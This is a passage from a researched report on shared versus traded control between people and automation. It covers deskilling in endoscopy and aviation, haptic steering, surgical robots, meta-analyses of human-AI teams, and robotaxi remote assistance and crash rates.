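Reviewers disagree about how strongly the Polish result supports deskilling. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* treats it as a sign that skill degradation "may indeed occur", while *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it an early signal. Some other evidence cited for deskilling shows automation bias, in which AI misleads people while they are using it. For example, Human-AI Coevolution, a research catalogue, lists a review by Heudel that includes a 12 percent rise in false-positive recalls when radiologists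 received wrong AI prompts. This does not show that the radiologists had become worse at reading scans without AI.

### Has the skill moved elsewhere?

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply to the Polish study, that "skill reallocation" describes the study's findings better than deskilling. If software reliably spots polyps, an endoscopist can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall, judging which growths matter and deciding what to do next. They consider this shift harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or wrong.

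The Polish study does not support the claim that reallocation is already happening. Budzyń and colleagues measured what endoscopists found, not whether they had become better at anything else. To show reallocation, researchers would have to measure the new skill as well as the old one.

Improving at one skill might not make up for losing another in an emergency. A surgeon may become excellent at checking a robot's plans while losing the ability to suture. On most days this could be a good exchange for her and her patients, but her new skill would not help her finish suturing a join by hand if the robot stopped halfway.

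### Pilots who could fly but lost track of the route

Airline pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than surgeons or drivers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

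Casner and colleagues distinguished pilots' hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls, from their cognitive skills, such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising a fault. An older experiment had found that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills fairly well but lost much of their cognitive skill.

The airline pilots showed a similar pattern. Their hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly sound, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows a pilot how to steer) turned off. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the route without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

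All but one of the pilots could still tune the older navigation equipment correctly. They more often failed to check their charts, work out where they were or decide what came next.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
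|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Almost everybody noticed that something was wrong, but noticing was often not enough to prevent the consequences.

Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation does, and lose them if they don't. The correlation is weak evidence that inattention erodes these skills, because the study had only 16 pilots and those who daydreamed may have been worse navigators to begin with.

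The study had no record of how the pilots performed before they used automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. But they all reported extensive early training in the older navigation method, and none had practised it recently. It is therefore more plausible that their skill faded than that they never learned the method.

### What researchers have measured in drivers

Driving also combines hand-eye and cognitive skills. If drivers resemble pilots, someone who has used automation for years will still be able to steer and brake, but may be worse at predicting that a lorry is about to change lanes or at choosing a safe gap in fast traffic.

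The driving experiments covered much shorter periods. The harsh braking and swerving in the BMW simulator came after about 14 minutes of automated driving, too short a time for anyone to forget how to drive. The two IIHS trials lasted a month for each driver but did not test whether anyone's manual driving had worsened.

Neither kind of study can show what happens over ten years. To find out, researchers would have to test people before they started using automation and again several years later, on the kinds of road where they normally let the car drive. They would also need a comparison group that kept driving by hand, because age and experience also affect how people drive.

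Partial automation may reduce drivers' manual practice less than the flight computer reduced pilots'. An owner who uses it only on motorways still practises steering when she drives in town. But she may go months without merging or overtaking by hand at high speed, and a motorway is where she is most likely to have to do so. A teenager who learns in a car with automation may never acquire those skills, which would be a more serious problem.

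### Requiring people to practise

Aviation rules limit how long pilots can go without practice. According to Casner and colleagues, US pilots can fly in visual conditions without passengers after almost two years of inactivity, but the limit for the more demanding instrument flying is six months. An ordinary driving licence generally has no comparable requirement.

The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, but none practised navigating without the flight computer. A limit on inactivity would not reveal this lack of practice. Similarly, requiring drivers to cover a certain distance each year would achieve little if the car did the driving. A useful requirement has to specify the skill and make the person perform it without automation.

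Van de Sande and colleagues propose that endoscopists regularly practise with the AI off. In another letter in the same exchange, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees. The proposal makes most sense for trainees, who still need to build the skill. For experienced endoscopists, the Polish study is weak support, because the AI was already off for nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period. If AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent work without it did not prevent that fall.

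Hospitals could at least record endoscopists' performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, good results with the software could hide a decline in how well they perform without it.

### Simulators and second consoles

Simulators let people practise rare failures without risking a patient or a crash. Some of Beane's successful residents used them heavily, but these residents were also unusually determined, so it is unclear how much the simulators helped. Surgical teams who rehearsed a cardiac arrest during robotic surgery began CPR much sooner by the third round, which is stronger evidence that simulation helps. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers also took over faster the second time than the first.

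Both results come from tasks that people repeated within a study, so they provide little evidence of how long the improvement lasts or whether it extends to an unfamiliar failure. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better on the three faults than those who did not. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would teach pilots to recognise those failures but not to diagnose new ones. Simulator training should therefore vary the fault and give no warning of it.

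In robotic surgery, a dual console gives the teacher and the trainee separate sets of controls. This should make it safer to let a resident operate, because the teacher can take over without changing seats. But it also makes taking over easier, and surgeons already took over too often from the residents Beane studied. A second console does not increase the surgeon's need for the resident's help. Hospitals would probably also have to set a minimum amount of operating time for residents and accept that some operations will take longer.

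Professional bodies have begun to treat skill loss as an ethical issue. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), guidance from the American College of Physicians in *Annals of Internal Medicine* presents deskilling as a risk for which physicians are responsible, as well as a systemic problem. Holding experienced doctors responsible is reasonable if they can choose when to work without AI. But a resident who gets ten minutes at the console cannot decide to take more, so the surgeon and the hospital have to be mainly responsible for her training.

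## Designs in which human and machine control together

Drivers and surgeons tend to pay less attention and get less practice when a machine does the work and they only watch. One remedy is to keep them working and have the machine help. This applies the complementary view and aims for what Shneiderman recommends, high automation with high human control.

Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up the ten-level scale, also distinguished shared control, in which a human and a computer work on the same task at the same time, from traded control, in which they take turns. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control together with steering assistance trades control of speed and shares control of steering.

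*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) limits "shared control" to tasks that the human or the machine could also do alone in the right conditions. A warning light does not count, because the driver still has to decide what to do and do it.

### When driver and machine both turn the wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver feels the machine's steering through her hands ("haptic" means relating to touch). The steering wheel stays connected to the road wheels, and an electric motor also acts on it:

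1. Software compares the car's path with a target path.
2. It calculates the torque, or turning force, that would bring the car back to the target.
3. The motor applies that torque to the steering wheel.
4. The driver feels the pull and goes along with it or resists.
5. The car moves, and the cycle starts again.

*Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (2015) models the wheel as the meeting point of three torques:

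net torque = driver's torque + motor's torque + road's torque

Suppose that a driver pushes the steering wheel left with 3 newton-metres (N·m) of torque and the motor pushes it right with 2 N·m. Ignoring the road's torque, which mostly pulls the wheels straight, the steering wheel turns left as if she had pushed with 1 N·m and the motor were off. It turns the way she wants, but it feels heavy.

Whether the driver can always overpower the steering motor depends on how much torque it is allowed to apply. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes an experiment that adjusted steering assistance to the activity of the driver's forearm muscles. The equipment could produce 70 N·m, but the researchers limited the assistance to 5 N·m. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, 5 N·m feels like a weight of about 2.7 kilograms hanging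 from the rim, which most adults can easily overcome. At 70 N·m, the weight would be about 38 kilograms.

A driver can hold the wheel without having any control over it. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for teaching people to race. At its highest level of assistance, the motor cancels whatever torque the driver applies, so she feels the wheel move but her steering has no effect on the car.

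The driver can also claim more authority by holding the wheel more firmly. *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (2020) treats firmness as a sign of how much authority each side claims. A simplified version imagines two springs, each pulling the wheel towards a different angle. If the driver's spring has stiffness *k*<sub>D</sub> and the machine's has stiffness *k*<sub>M</sub>, the wheel settles at:

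steering angle = (*k*<sub>D</sub> × driver's angle + *k*<sub>M</sub> × machine's angle) / (*k*<sub>D</sub> + *k*<sub>M</sub>)

This is a weighted average in which the driver's share is *k*<sub>D</sub>/(*k*<sub>D</sub> + *k*<sub>M</sub>). If she steers for 10 degrees and the machine for 0, the wheel settles at 5 degrees when their stiffness is equal, and at 7.5 when she holds it three times as firmly as the machine does. Her authority over the wheel still grows at the machine's expense, but she can take more of it instantly, without finding a switch.

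A simulation study, *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022), distinguishes two kinds of disagreement between driver and machine. They may be attempting different manoeuvres, as when the driver wants to overtake and the machine is set to stay in the lane, or they may be following different paths through the same manoeuvre. The driver can feel from the pull of the steering wheel that the machine's path differs from hers, but not why. The sensors may have detected a motorcycle in her blind spot or misread an old lane marking.

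### Machines that act only near a collision

With protective intervention, the person does all the driving until a crash is close. Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar example. The car repeatedly estimates the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. The car brakes when that time falls below a threshold, for which de Winter and colleagues give 0.8 seconds as an example.

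A threshold this late works much better in town than on a motorway. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment it is 0.8 seconds from a stationary obstacle, the results are roughly:

| Speed | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 7 m | The car stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 11 m | 14 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 22 m | 73 km/h |

If the car braked earlier, it would prevent more crashes, but it would also brake more often when the driver was about to steer round the obstacle. The threshold for braking therefore determines how much authority the driver keeps.

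Protective intervention largely avoids the problem of inattentive supervisors because it gives people nothing to supervise. As Abbink points out, nobody holds down the accelerator and trusts emergency braking to keep the car safe. Protective intervention also has better evidence behind it than partial automation, since research cited by the NTSB found that it reduces crashes.

### Boundaries that a surgeon can feel

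Some robots for bone surgery reverse this arrangement by limiting where the surgeon can move the cutting tool. One example is Stryker's Mako, a robotic arm used in hip and knee replacement. As with the TSolution One, the surgeon first approves a plan and registers it to the patient's bone, but she then moves the tool herself while the arm holds it. The arm follows her hand with little resistance inside the planned region and pushes back at the edge.

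The simplest version of such a boundary is a stiff spring that acts only on one side:

resisting force = stiffness × distance past the boundary

Suppose the arm's stiffness at the boundary is 20 newtons per millimetre. A surgeon who pushes on the tool with 10 newtons goes half a millimetre too far, and one who pushes with 40 newtons goes 2 millimetres too far. A stiffer arm enforces the boundary more precisely but makes it harder for the surgeon to override.

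The surgeon decides how to move and when to stop, and the robot prevents only movements that her own plan rules out. This is only Level 1 on the surgical autonomy scale, although the robot can physically stop her.

The boundary is only as accurate as the registration. If the computer's model of the bone is 2 millimetres out of place, the boundary is too, and the surgeon will feel firm resistance in the wrong place. She might also take the absence of resistance as proof that a cut is safe, which would be a form of automation bias. Soft tissue is harder to protect this way because the boundary would have to move with the tissue.

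### Should drivers share control or trade it?

The article by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink grew out of ten years of classroom debates. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter for traded control, and Petermeijer judges between them. De Winter begins with six pitfalls of automation, which both sides accept:

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Abbink's case for shared control | De Winter's reply |
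|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness | The driver does not know what is happening on the road, or which functions are on | She continuously feels what the automation is doing | The forces are sometimes too weak to feel, so she may not know whether it is on |
| Deskilling | Her manual skill fades | She keeps steering | Physical guidance can hamper learning |
| Unbalanced workload | She has too little to do, then suddenly too much | Her workload stays steadier | Status lights and hands-on warnings add work |
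| Behavioural adaptation | She uses the safety gain to drive faster or take other risks | This still happens, but designers can allow for it | Automatic speed limits would prevent speeding directly |
| Misuse | She relies on the system too much | She can feel its limits | Serious cases are rare, and engineers learn from them |
| Disuse | She does not use a system that would help | She can correct it without switching it off | Opposing forces are annoying, so she turns it off |

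Abbink's strongest point is that sharing and trading control are two ways to connect a driver to the same automation. Since the automation is imperfect either way, he wants the arrangement that makes its mistakes easier to catch. Trading control works in aviation, he argues, because pilots are selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have more time to deal with a problem. A driver has none of these advantages. He compares good steering assistance to riding a horse, where horse and rider feel each other's intentions. Once carmakers can take responsibility for what the automation does, he too would prefer traded control.

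De Winter's strongest point is that people often perform worse than the machine. Automation already keeps a car in the middle of its lane more accurately than a driver does, so sending its commands through the driver's hands makes little sense if accuracy is the aim. Drivers also make fatal mistakes, which shared control still allows.

His best evidence is a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on emergency steering around a pedestrian. When the automation worked properly and had full control, it avoided every collision. Drivers who shared the wheel with it sometimes steered wrongly and crashed. When the researchers made it steer into oncoming traffic, full automation did worse. De Winter combines these results on the assumption that the automation is right in 99 percent of emergencies:

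| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| The machine alone | 10 |
| Both, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Both, with weak guidance | 228 |

He adds that the machine alone would still do better if it were right only 75 percent of the time. But the calculation counts only real emergencies. A car spends nearly all its time in ordinary traffic, where a false alarm could make it swerve out of a safe lane, and the table omits any resulting crashes. Abbink also objects that emergency systems fall outside the debate because they act faster than any driver could. De Winter replies that this excludes the best examples of traded control by definition.

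Petermeijer accuses both men of picking convenient results. He proposes that traded control suits simple, structured roads, where a car can give plenty of warning or bring itself to safety, and that shared control suits more complicated places, where nobody can predict when the automation will fail. He expects drivers will have to steer alone in the most complicated city traffic. His proposal fits the takeover experiments, in which short warnings led to harsh braking and swerving. But his graph of which arrangement works best at each level of complexity is a hypothesis, and the three men call for experiments that compare shared and traded control using identical automation.

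### How much shared steering helps

The measured benefits in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study cited by de Winter and colleagues, Melman and colleagues found that drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering alone and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, they would have needed about 15 percent more road to stop. When the researchers made the guidance fade above a certain speed, the drivers no longer sped up.

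Shared control may help more when drivers have to avoid an obstacle. According to *Buzz Buzz* (2026), Mulder and Abbink found that drivers with 1.4 seconds to react hit an obstacle in 15.2 percent of cases with shared control and in 21.2 percent without it.

The evidence on sudden failures is well known but uncertain. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. In their account, drivers who had shared control stayed in the lane, while every driver who had left the steering to the machine went off the road. *Buzz Buzz* reports that in the same experiment, drivers using full automation recovered and stayed on the road. Because these accounts conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

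Drivers can keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention to the road. De Winter counts Volvo's Pilot Assist as haptic shared control, and in the month-long IIHS trial drivers were distracted more often with it than without it, even though it required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Petermeijer warns of drivers who are "hands-on" but "mind-off". Pilot Assist may do so much of the steering that the driver has little left to contribute. If so, the trial is evidence against that product more than against shared control in general. Still, the trial is the closest thing to long-term evidence from real roads, and it does not support Abbink's view.

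Drivers' opinions depend heavily on how the system handles disagreement. In a test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues, the automation steered uncomfortably close to a parked car. Under traded control, drivers could take over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could steer against it while it stayed on. They preferred shared control, despite the opposing force. But in a study of trust in commercially available systems, drivers rated lane-keeping assistance, which pulls at the wheel, lower than adaptive cruise control.

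George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied disagreement between driver and car more closely. In a simulator, 24 people repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With shared control, the driver had to overpower the steering motor. With traded control, a torque of just 0.2 N·m gave the driver full control of the steering, and the automation began to take it back once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

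The more the driver's torque conflicted with the car's, the less she felt that the car understood her intentions. Participants also said they felt less in control when the car resisted their steering, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they already wanted to go. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because the participants were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university community. The researchers had also warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, so the experiment shows how people correct a system they distrust, not whether they would notice a failure after the system had worked well for months.

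### When the help is taken away

A driver who has always shared the steering with a machine may struggle to steer alone. Studies have often found that physically guiding a person's movement does not help them learn it and can make learning worse. One explanation is that learners come to depend on the guidance and never have to correct their own errors.

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid this by gradually reducing the assistance as the driver's racing improved. At first the computer controlled the steering wheel completely, and by the end the driver felt only the road through it. Drivers who trained this way became faster and more consistent than those who taught themselves or had full assistance throughout. This supports using shared control for teaching, provided that it is designed so that drivers eventually no longer need it. An ordinary lane-keeping system is not designed for this and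 gives the same amount of help however long the driver has used it.

For drivers who already know how to steer, the danger may be smaller. In a 1958 experiment that de Winter and colleagues describe, people practised keeping a model plane level for up to eight hours and then stopped for one or two years. They were worse when they came back but recovered in about 15 minutes, though a driver in an emergency would usually have much less time than that.

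### Help that adjusts to the operator

Assistance fixed at one level is too strong at some moments and too weak at others. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) used a computer simulation to test automation that gives up control when the driver is steering firmly enough and takes more control when she is not. The driver's grip is hard to interpret, however, because a tight grip may mean that she has seen the obstacle and knows what to do, or that she is frightened and about to steer the wrong way.

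Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, used brain activity and eye movements instead. Surgeons need suction to clear blood from their view, but a surgeon who operates the suction tool from the console has to stop her main work to do it. In their system:

1. Electrodes on the scalp record electrical activity in the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), while special glasses track the eyes and pupils.
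2. A neural network judges whether the user's mental workload is high or low.
3. If it is high, the robot finds the largest pool of blood in the camera image.
4. A marker on the screen shows the user where the suction tool will go, so that she can keep her instruments clear.
5. The robot removes the blood while she continues sewing.

Students tested this on an early da Vinci robot with simulated bleeding:

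| | User controlled suction | Robot controlled suction |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 486 s | 334 s |
| Switches between tools | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Workload, as users rated it | 35 | 23 |
| Blood remaining in view | 13% | 14% |

The students finished almost a third sooner and found the work easier, with no significant difference in the amount of blood. This clearly illustrates the complementary view, because the machine did more and the user had more time for the part that needed her skill. The study was small, however. The paper gives the number of participants as 10 in one place and 8 in another, and none of them was operating on a patient.

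The experiment does not show that detecting the user's workload helped. Barragan and colleagues compared their system only with manual suction, so a robot that started whenever the camera detected blood might have done as well. The workload detector was right about 80 percent of the time at best and needed at least 25 seconds of data, which is slow for a sudden bleed. Its estimate of the users' workload did not fall significantly when the robot helped, even though the users said the work was easier.

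### The case for enhancing surgeons

Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, want engineers to build more robots that share control with the surgeon and stop treating full autonomy as the goal. They observe that most surgical robots are at one end of the autonomy scale or the other. The da Vinci has almost no intelligence, while machines such as ROBODOC, which prepares bone, work from a plan with the surgeon out of the control loop. Both kinds are easier to build than a robot that shares control, because neither has to predict what the surgeon will do next.

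In their alternative, "robot-enhanced surgery", the robot would measure the surgeon's movements, gaze and stress, compare her work with a model of expert surgery, and give her help that suits her skill. They argue that surgeons can deal with the unexpected while machines still cannot, and that nobody has settled who would be to blame if an autonomous robot harmed a patient.

The argument for keeping the surgeon is stronger than the argument that enhancement will be easier. A robot that helps her operate well needs a definition of good surgery, and Battaglia and colleagues concede that researchers have no agreed measure of surgical expertise. They identify judging skill in real time and planning the next action as the greatest barriers to both automated and semi-automated surgery. Their review found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected patients' outcomes, so in 2021 there was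 no evidence that either enhancement or replacement was better for patients. SRT-H has since recovered from some unexpected events on its own, though only on organs outside the body.

### Does joint control beat either party alone?

Abbink says that a human and a machine sharing control do better than either alone. In a study by Mulder and colleagues, drivers sharing control with a steering system kept to their lane better than drivers steering by hand or the system steering alone. But the system was designed to guide drivers gently, so having it steer alone was an unfair test of what automation can do. De Winter points out that in the same data, stronger guidance outperformed human drivers. The study shows that a driver and a weak machine can do better together than either alone, but not whether a driver would improve a good machine.

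*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means that the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95 percent confidence interval |
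|---|---|---|
| With the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| With the better of the two, when the human is better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| With the better of the two, when the AI is better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

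People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the same pattern in recent experiments with generative AI, with an effect of +0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of the two. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the team checked only a small sample by hand, so its agreement with the earlier result is more reliable than its exact figures.

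Neither analysis covers steering or surgery. About 85 percent of the results in the 2024 study came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list, usually after seeing the AI's answer. Continuous control differs in at least two ways that could favour combining human and machine. A driver's torque on the wheel adds to the machine's, so she can adjust hers from moment to moment instead of accepting or rejecting the machine's whole answer. She also sees the result of each adjustment almost at once. A re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that combinations do better when people find out how their decisions turned out and the AI explains its advice. Drivers get constant feedback, but the machine's torque on the wheel does little to explain why it is steering that way.

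### When adding a human lowers performance

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the danger with an earlier experiment in which people used AI advice on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI.

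The condition can be written down. Let *p* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, *h* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *m* the share of its correct answers that she spoils. Adding her improves the result only if:

(1 − *p*)*h* > *pm*

If a machine is right 73 percent of the time, a person who can overrule it improves on its results only if the share of its errors she corrects is more than 2.7 times the share of its correct answers she spoils. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the first share must be more than 99 times the second. Even a careful person will find that hard, because she has few errors to correct and many chances to interfere.

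Emergency steering resembles these decision tasks more than ordinary driving does. The driver has time for only one choice and no time for feedback, which may be why human input did so much harm in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment. This favours a design in which the driver steers in normal traffic and the machine acts alone in emergencies, as long as it rarely mistakes normal traffic for an emergency.

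The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong in surgery. Vaccaro and colleagues note that including a human may be worthwhile if she prevents rare but very serious mistakes, even if average accuracy falls. For example, a surgeon who interrupts ten good stitches but stops one cut into an artery lowers the robot's score, but she probably saves the patient.

For most operations, no machine could do the whole job alone either, so the useful comparison is with the surgeon working unaided. The suction robot improves on unaided surgery by doing one job while the surgeon does another. In the 2026 update, combinations that divided the work in this way tended to do better than others, although the analysis cannot show that the division was the cause. Only three experiments in the 2024 study had assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance.

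## What automation does to the autonomy of passengers and patients

A passenger in a driverless taxi can sleep through the journey because the car brings itself to safety. Unlike a Level 3 driver, she never has to be ready to take over, but she also gives up the authority to do so. She chooses the destination and can end the ride early, but she cannot brake or steer if she sees a hazard that the car has missed.

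People outside the car keep some control over it, starting with regulators, who decide where it may operate. According to Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger operating area in November 2025 that includes San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Within the permitted area, the company decides which streets to serve and what to charge. By August 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

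### Help from remote staff

Driverless vehicles can also ask a person for advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. He was answering US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about such staff. In its own letter to Markey, published with Interiano's, Waymo describes how a request works:

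1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question to an available agent.
2. It keeps driving itself while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anybody answers.
3. Otherwise, the agent answers the question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car.

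The exchange takes seconds, so it cannot help a car avoid a sudden collision. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars continuously or drive them. Specially trained Waymo staff can remotely move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had done so only in training. Tesla's staff, by contrast, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

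All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help, but staffing levels give a rough upper limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, the staff could handle at most three or four per ride, but the true number could be far lower.

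Markey's office argues that frequent help from remote staff would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. How often a vehicle requests help matters, but so does what it does when no one responds. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the road safely in that case. A vehicle that reliably did this would not need remote staff to keep people safe, though its passengers might still need them to reach their destination.

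Remote staff can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's software can reject bad advice, but it requests help when its confidence is low, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

The office also worries about delays in communication with Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. This difference is small compared with the seconds an agent needs to answer a question, though it would matter more if the agents were driving. Markey's office says he plans legislation on the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays, and reporting.

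### How often Waymo's cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts all crashes regardless of fault:

| | Estimate for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
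| Crashes with any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| *Injury crashes of particular types* | | | |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least. Domonoske (2026) points out in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that a human driver can still run into the back of a robotaxi, and that the robotaxi can do little about it.

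The estimate for human drivers comes from police crash records and mileage data. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure, because an estimated 32 percent of them go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. Waymo's researchers have published these methods in peer-reviewed journals, but they are assessing their own company's cars.

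IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent check. Its researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those crashes a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. But IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

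The two analyses agree less about individual cities. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90 percent. IIHS found only a 35 percent reduction there in all police-reportable crashes, compared with 71 percent in Los Angeles and 76 percent in Phoenix. In Austin, where data were limited, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so their results need not match, but the gap suggests that the size of the benefit in a city depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

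Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Domonoske reports that many safety experts want a comparison with professional drivers, or at least well-behaved ones. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. To match Waymo's rate, such drivers would need 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver.

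The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In the United States, roughly one person dies per 80 million miles of human driving. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over Waymo's total distance is only three or four, which is too few for a precise comparison.

Crash rates per mile also make a taxi service look safer if it drives many miles without passengers. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, found that only 54 percent of Waymo's miles in California carried a passenger. If that share applied everywhere, a person who switched from her own car to Waymo would cause about 1.85 miles of driving for every mile she travelled. Injury crashes per mile travelled with a passenger would then be about two-thirds lower than for human drivers, instead of 82 percent lower. Human taxi drivers also cover empty miles, so this adjustment matters most for people who would otherwise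 drive themselves.

Some harm never appears in crash rates. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and makes it late, the delay does not count as a crash. Waymo also leaves out crashes without contact, to match the police data, so a cyclist's fall is not counted if she swerves to avoid a Waymo car and never touches it.

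### Who gains from not having to drive

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, distinguish three ways in which automated cars can affect a person's autonomy:

- **Driving decisions.** She may want to decide for herself when to overtake, how fast to go or how much room to give a cyclist.
- **A good life through mobility.** She needs to travel in order to work, see friends and get medical care.
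- **Public decisions about transport.** She should have some influence over which vehicles her society develops and how it regulates them.

They argue that the first two require conflicting designs. A person who wants to make driving decisions needs a car that shares control with her, while a blind person needs one that requires no driver. Someone who cannot drive by hand probably cannot supervise a machine or take over from it either.

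This conflict between designs need not be a conflict for any one person. A blind passenger loses no driving decisions to a robotaxi because she had none to make, and a keen driver loses none as long as she can still buy and use an ordinary car. The conflict becomes serious if one kind of car replaces the other.

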